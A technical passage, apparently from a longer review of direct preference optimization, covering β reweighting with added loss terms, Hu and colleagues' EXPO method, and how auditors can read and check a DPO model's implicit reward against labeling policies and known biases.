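| Constant margin, γ = 1 | 0.528, 0.301, 0.171 | the same |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.495, 0.296, 0.209 | 0.505, 0.290, 0.205 |
| Supervised loss on winners, weight 1 | 0.426, 0.335, 0.239 | 0.465, 0.322, 0.213 |
| Exploration bonus, weight 0.1 | 0.484, 0.308, 0.208 | 0.459, 0.319, 0.222 |

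Reweighting works with a margin, even though the margin distorts the implicit reward and makes it depend on the mix of pairs, because reweighting only requires training to fit the same reward at every β. In plain DPO, β and the log ratio appear only as a product, so doubling β and halving every log ratio leaves the loss unchanged. The same is true with a margin, label smoothing or a fixed offset, as long as the developer keeps the margin or offset at the same size in units of reward.

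The supervised loss contains log π(y_w) without β, so halving the log ratios changes it. At every β, it pulls the policy toward the winners' distribution of 0.489, 0.333 and 0.178, which is flatter than plain DPO's policy at β = 1 but sharper than its policy at β = 2. The supervised loss therefore lowers a's probability from 0.571 to 0.518 at β = 1, but raises it from 0.453 to 0.465 at β = 2. Reweighting the β = 1 policy carries the flattening over to β = 2, so it predicts a decrease in a's probability there instead of an increase.

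Doubling the weight of the supervised loss along with β doesn't fix this. Retraining then gives 0.471, 0.323 and 0.206, which is further from the prediction, because the winners' distribution still doesn't change with β. A developer who tries several values of β with a supervised loss therefore also changes the reward the model learns. The implicit reward of a over b is 0.48 at β = 1 and 0.74 at β = 2, while the true difference is 0.69.

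Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so reweighting gives the policy that reinforcement learning would produce from that reward at the new β. Retraining with the modified loss at that β need not give the same policy. For length-normalized DPO, a developer can predict the retrained policy by recovering the reward with the correct formula and then solving for the policy at the new β. For the supervised loss and the exploration bonus, the calculation would also require the mix of pairs in the data.

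Plain DPO can also fail the test when each pair has only one label, because the implicit reward then depends on when training stopped. Reweighting is still exact for a pair if both runs stop at the same implicit reward difference, but training both for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee this.

### Very small and very large β

The reweighting formula also implies that DPO's policy approaches the reference as β grows. As β shrinks toward zero, the policy approaches one that always gives the highest-reward response, provided that people sometimes disagree about each pair. Hu and colleagues call this behavior weak interpolation and regard it as a defect because the model loses all variety.

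They would prefer the small-β end to be a policy that reproduces people's choices, which they call BT-optimal, after Bradley and Terry. Its probabilities satisfy

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = π*(y₁) / [π*(y₁) + π*(y₂)]

A loss has strong interpolation if its minimizer moves from the BT-optimal policy to the reference policy as the tradeoff parameter changes. DPO with a very small β does not approach the BT-optimal policy. For example, if people like two answers almost equally and dislike a third, the BT-optimal policy gives the first two about equally often, while DPO with a very small β always gives the slightly better one.

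Hu and colleagues prove that neither DPO nor IPO has strong interpolation. They extend the result to every loss that compares the winner and the loser only through their ratios π/π_ref, a family that includes f-DPO. Such a loss determines how far the policy moves from the reference on each pair. Reaching the same BT-optimal policy from every reference would require the size of that move to depend on the reference too.

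In the three-response example, the BT-optimal policy is 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which is also DPO's policy at β = 1. The two policies match only because the reference is uniform. With reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, DPO does not produce the BT-optimal policy at any β.

Hu and colleagues confirmed the theorem on the small problem they had used to test weight decay. At a tradeoff parameter of 0.00001, DPO, IPO and f-DPO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence all put their probability on one response. However, weak interpolation is what optimizing the RLHF objective should produce, since nothing rewards variety once the penalty disappears. It is a defect if a developer wants a spread of answers that matches people's choices, but not if the developer wants the best answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that strong interpolation may matter only in some applications.

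### References that are already good

Their second theorem concerns a reference that is already BT-optimal on some prompts (the good ones) but not on others (the bad ones). They prove that if a loss from the same family improves the policy on the bad prompts, it must make the policy worse on some good ones. The proof takes a good prompt and a bad prompt on which people have the same preference between two responses. Minimizing the loss changes the log ratio by the same amount on both, so any change that improves the policy on the bad prompt moves it away from its optimum on the good one.

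For example, suppose the reference in the three-response example is already 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. DPO at β = 1 multiplies these probabilities by 4, 2 and 1 again and normalizes them, giving 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048. The policy is now worse by Hu and colleagues' standard, but its average reward has risen from 0.99 to 1.19. Exact RLHF would make the same change, because it also starts from the reference and shifts probability toward responses with higher reward.

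The experiment has one good prompt and one bad prompt. On the bad prompt, the BT-optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while the reference gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. As β fell, DPO's policy moved away from the BT-optimal policy on the good prompt and got no closer to it on the bad prompt. People like the first and third responses equally, so DPO keeps them at the reference's ratio of three to one at every β. A developer who considers that ratio a mistake can't correct it by changing β.

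### Explicit preference optimization

Hu and colleagues conclude that a loss doesn't need an implicit reward at all. They propose choosing the properties that the minimizer should have and proving them directly. Their first loss of this kind appeared as TYPO in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* presents it again as one of two versions of a method called EXPO:

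L(π) = E[log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w))] − w · E_ref[log π(y)]

The first part is lowest when the policy reproduces people's choices. The second, which averages over the reference's responses, is lowest when the policy equals the reference. As the weight w goes from zero to infinity, the minimizer therefore goes from the BT-optimal policy to the reference, which is strong interpolation. If the reference is BT-optimal on a prompt, it minimizes both parts, so it is the minimizer on that prompt at every w.

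This loss has the form of contrastive preference optimization, although its motivation is different. The first part is the DPO loss without a reference model, at β = 1, and the second is a supervised loss on the reference model's responses instead of the winning responses.

The supervised part gives EXPO an advantage over DPO when each pair has one label. Suppose a prompt has two responses, the reference gives each a probability of 1/2, and the first always wins. DPO drives the first response's probability to 1 at every β, but EXPO with w = 1 sets it to 3/4, so the reference still affects the policy.

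The BT-optimal policy is a questionable target for text, though. It minimizes a reference-free loss, so it would produce mostly random strings. A positive w counteracts this, but no developer would want a policy from the small-w end of the range.

Hu and colleagues also argue that early stopping and weight decay can break DPO's link to RLHF but can't undermine EXPO, whose derivation never used that link. This is only partly convincing, because their theorems describe the exact minimizer, and early stopping can keep EXPO from reaching it too. Early stopping affects preservation less. On a prompt where the reference is already BT-optimal, the expected gradient of the EXPO loss is zero from the start, so stopping early does no harm there unless updates for other prompts change the shared parameters.

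On Anthropic's dialogue data and on film reviews, both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with the second version, which pulls each predicted preference toward a weighted average of people's preference and the reference's:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.3% | 4.0% |
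| IPO | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| DPO | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| EXPO, second version | 14.6% | 20.3% |

EXPO outperforms DPO only after correction for length. In a separate test with 25 answers per prompt, both versions of EXPO gave more varied answers than DPO, consistent with EXPO's aim of not favoring a single response. The share of distinct two-word phrases was 0.33 to 0.35 with EXPO and 0.29 with DPO.

With EXPO, a developer can predict the policy at very small and very large w, and can predict that good behavior on a prompt will survive training. But the developer can't calculate the policies in between from one trained model. In the three-response example, the first version with w = 1 gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.424, 0.330 and 0.246. If the a–c pair is ten times as frequent as each of the others, the probabilities become 0.449, 0.331 and 0.220. Finding the policy at another w would require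 knowing the mix of pairs or doing a new training run. With plain DPO, the developer can calculate the policy at every β from two models and one exponent.

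## Auditing a model through its implicit reward

An auditor can use the trained model and its reference model to calculate what DPO training rewarded, without the developers' data or a separate reward model. The calculation is simple, but the reliability of the result depends on the loss and on how accurate the implicit reward is for text outside the training set.

### What an auditor can compute

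To compute the implicit reward of a response, the auditor adds up the log probabilities of its tokens given the prompt under the trained model, subtracts the same sum under the reference model, and multiplies the result by β. These rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. Suppose β = 0.1 and one answer to a prompt has a log probability of −210 under the trained model and −225 under the reference model, while a second answer has −180 and −185. The implicit rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, so labelers should prefer the first answer 73% of the time, although the trained model is far more likely to write the second.

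The auditor can then compare these predictions with the developers' published labeling policy. If labelers were instructed to choose the shorter of two correct answers, the auditor writes such pairs and counts how often the shorter answer gets the higher implicit reward. If the developers also published agreement rates, the auditor can compare the strength of the preferences. When labelers chose one answer over another two times in three, the predicted preference for that answer should be close to 67%.

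When the implicit reward doesn't match the labelers' preferences, an auditor can't determine why from the trained and reference models alone. In the three-response example, people prefer a to b 67% of the time. After training with the supervised loss at weight 1, the log ratio puts a ahead of b by only 0.48, which implies a preference of 62%. The auditor might conclude that labelers were less sure about a than the developers claimed. Plain DPO would have produced exactly the same model from labelers who preferred a to b 62% of the time, b to c 66% of the time and a to c 76% of the time. For the a–b pair alone, plain DPO with 14% of the labels flipped at random would also imply 62%. The auditor needs the training recipe to know that the supervised loss caused the gap.

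The error can be much larger. With the lopsided mix of pairs that reversed the order of b and c, the log ratio implies that people prefer b to c only 41% of the time. An auditor could easily mistake this error for a sign that labelers ignored their instructions.

### Accuracy on new text

Plain DPO has no added term to distort the reading, but its implicit reward can still be wrong about text it wasn't trained on. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared it with explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds from the same starting models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on one of three preference datasets, then measured accuracy, meaning how often the preferred answer got the higher reward.

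On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit and explicit reward models performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time. Across the test sets with distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

Those datasets differed from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time, using Gemma 2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 judged. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model in both cases. Auditors will often face both changes, since they tend to write their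 own prompts and test answers the developers never collected.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ran a similar comparison on six models with one to eight billion parameters. They also cite RewardBench, a benchmark of fixed preference pairs, among the earlier work that found implicit rewards to generalize worse. Their own results are more mixed:

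| Training data | Test data | Explicit model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
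| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

When trained on one set of mathematics pairs and tested on another, the implicit reward scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while the explicit model was almost perfect. After training on chat, however, the implicit reward scored ten points higher than the explicit model on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The two studies also differ on held-out chat data, where one found no real difference and the other found a gap of more than ten points. Different training settings could be responsible.

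These figures concern only which of two answers gets the higher reward. Neither study directly tested whether an auditor can also interpret the size of the difference.

### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how each kind of reward is learned. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's final hidden state, a vector that represents the whole text. Raising one answer's score in training therefore also tends to raise the scores of answers with similar vectors, which often have similar meanings. The implicit reward is instead a sum over particular tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the other tokens that could appear in its place.

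Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and a third token 0.1. If a small training step changes only the output layer and raises the log probability of "yes" by 0.042, it lowers that of "sure" by 0.048. The implicit reward of "sure" falls, although "sure" means the same as "yes", the answer that training favored.

In an experiment with opinion questions, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained four small models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit rewards still made no mistakes, but the implicit rewards favored agreement only about 2% of the time. An auditor who had tested the implicit rewards on those paraphrases would have concluded that the developers rewarded disagreement. Training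 on only eight answers makes this an extreme case, and rewording reduced accuracy much less in the UltraFeedback experiment. Still, an auditor should test each point in several wordings, including some from the training data if the developers have released it.

In the same paper, Razin and colleagues also reject the explanation that an implicit reward is less accurate because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the model's probability of giving a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). At β = 0.1 and a margin of 1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model gives a correct answer one time in a billion, the trained model may still do so only about once in 45,000 attempts.

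They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A one-billion-parameter model was trained to prefer valid cycles to invalid ones. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the trained model never generated a valid cycle. A high implicit reward for safe or correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will give them, and the auditor has to sample its output to find out.

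### Labeling new data with the implicit reward

The implicit reward has also proved useful in training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, in which a DPO-trained model writes 16 answers to each prompt. The answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward, after subtracting a length penalty, form a preference pair for another round of DPO. DICE also mixes in some of the original preference data. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr 7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model, without any new labels from people or other models.

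Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o label 500 pairs of answers written by Zephyr. The implicit reward agreed with 69.8% of these labels. An explicit reward model trained on the same preference data agreed with 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 preferences agreed with 65.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the implicit reward's lead over the model trained on the same data is probably real, but its lead over the other could be chance. This result is consistent with the earlier comparisons because here the implicit reward scored its own model's answers to prompts from its training dataset.

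Some of the agreement may come from a shared preference for long answers. In pairs chosen using the implicit reward without the length penalty, the winners averaged 1,031 characters longer than the losers. One round of training on these pairs, without the original data, raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate only from 12.7% to 13.3%. Adding only the length penalty raised it to 18.9%.

Lin and colleagues found similarly small gains with Gemma 2B and an uncorrected implicit reward. Two further rounds of training raised the win rate from 10.1% to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward, and to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model. The prompts in those rounds differed from those used to train the rewards.

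An auditor can use the length correction for some questions, but not to find out whether the labelers favored long answers. Chen and colleagues set the penalty so that the chosen and rejected answers had nearly the same average length, which assumes that length should make no difference. They also saw no steady improvement from bootstrapping beyond three rounds.

### When a penalty shifts the bias

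Correcting one bias can make another worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. This can happen because features such as length and confident wording tend to occur together in a model's answers. Suppose the long response a in the three-response example is cautious and the short responses b and c are blunt. Under plain DPO, the model gives a blunt answer 43% of the time. A length penalty of ln 2 per unit raises this to 60%, although the penalty does not depend on tone. Adding the penalty back to the implicit reward still recovers the true reward exactly, so an auditor who checks only the reward will miss the increase in blunt answers.

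To see whether this happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward came from a separate reward model, minus a penalty of λ for every 100 tokens. These are averages over four runs at each setting:

| λ | Answer length (tokens) | Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | Open-ended accuracy (TriviaQA) | Stated confidence |
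|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became less accurate on open-ended questions and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues explain this by arguing that reward models tend to favor confident wording and that a length penalty discourages hedging. The evidence for harm is better than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but only 4 of those came from higher confidence, and the researchers did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. They used one policy model, one reward model and one training dataset, and the 95% interval for open-ended accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%.

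None of these runs used DPO, but Lamparth and colleagues extend the argument to it mathematically, starting from the fact that length-penalized DPO has the same kind of penalized optimum as the GRPO runs. They prove that after someone edits an implicit reward to remove a bias, scores on a fixed set of test responses can't always distinguish an edit that worked from one that shifted the bias or made the answers worse, even if the auditor knows the true reward. The result covers scores that ignore the constant for each prompt. The proof keeps the test responses and reward differences the same and varies only the reference policy, which determines how length and other features occur together in the model's own answers. They expect the same result for changes to the DPO loss, such as an added length term, but do not prove it.

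As a remedy, they propose sampling answers from the model with and without the correction, then measuring both quality and features that the correction didn't target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts). None of the 30 published works on bias correction that they surveyed reports enough to show that one bias was removed without another replacing it.

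Their experiments with five explicit reward models also show why an auditor should measure bias within each prompt. A published method corrects for length by subtracting the average trend of reward with length. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled all the answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation grew slightly stronger, from 0.10 to 0.12. Pooling is even less suitable for implicit rewards, because they include an unknown constant that differs between prompts.

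### What developers need to record

Every audit requires the exact reference checkpoint, β and the scoring rule, including which tokens count and whether the loss sums or averages their log probabilities. If the developers replaced the reference between rounds, the auditor needs each reference and each round's β. If they used another kind of training after DPO, the auditor also needs the checkpoint from the end of DPO, because the final model's log ratio reflects both stages. The number of labels per pair and the stopping point matter too, because with one label per pair, the size of the implicit reward depends heavily on when training stopped.

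Added terms call for further records:

| Term | What to record | How the auditor uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset, such as a length penalty | Formula, sign, weight and any reward model behind it | Adds the offset back |
| Entropy term in the objective, or another divergence | Coefficient or divergence function | Chooses the right reward formula |
| Margin | Formula, size, treatment of ties and pair frequencies | Checks whether the margin is separable and, if not, estimates the distortion |
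| Label smoothing or flip correction | Assumed and measured flip rates, and pair frequencies | Separates changes made by the loss from weak preferences |
| Supervised loss | Weight, any division by length, source of the texts and pair frequencies | Estimates the pull toward the imitated texts |
| Exploration bonus | Weight in each round, sampling distribution, pair frequencies and the checkpoint's round | Judges how much the bonus inflated the reward |
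| Length normalization | How the developers counted length | Divides each implicit reward by the same length |

For terms that act at the reward stage, developers should also publish the full schedule of weights and explain how they chose which responses to compare.

Some published models come with part of this information. Chen and colleagues could compute Zephyr's implicit reward because both the trained model and its reference are public. The Llama 3 report gives a weight of 0.2 for the supervised loss term, and the Tülu 3 report makes clear that its β of 5 was used with a length-normalized loss. An auditor who didn't know about the normalization and applied the ordinary formula to a 500-token answer would overstate its reward by a factor of 500.

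An auditor can't tell from a weight of 0.2 how far the supervised loss moved the reward of any particular answer. The developers could show this by releasing a second model trained on the same pairs without the supervised loss. The auditor could then compare the two models' implicit rewards on any answer, though random variation between training runs would obscure small differences.

### Keeping a separate reward model

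Developers could also fit an explicit reward model to the same preference data and release it with the policy. In the three-response example, an auditor could use this model to see that the labels do support a 67% preference for a over b, and that the gap arose when the developers trained the policy. The training pairs are the best place to start this comparison, since Lin and colleagues found that both kinds of reward fit them about equally well. On new text, the two rewards can disagree just because they generalize differently.

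An explicit reward model is easier to inspect. It scores an answer in a single pass without a reference model, it is more robust to rewording, and other researchers can test it without access to the policy. But it doesn't describe what the policy learned. Lamparth and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. With PPO, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.61. Reward models of similar accuracy led to substantially different results.

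The implicit reward, together with the reference and β, determines every probability the policy assigns. An auditor who also has the explicit reward can subtract the implicit reward from it for several answers to the same prompt. If the policy is the KL-regularized optimum of the explicit reward, the difference is the same for every answer. After supervised training in the example, the difference is 0.95 for a, 0.74 for b and 0.72 for c. The larger difference for a shows that, relative to b and c, the policy gives less probability to a than the labels justify.
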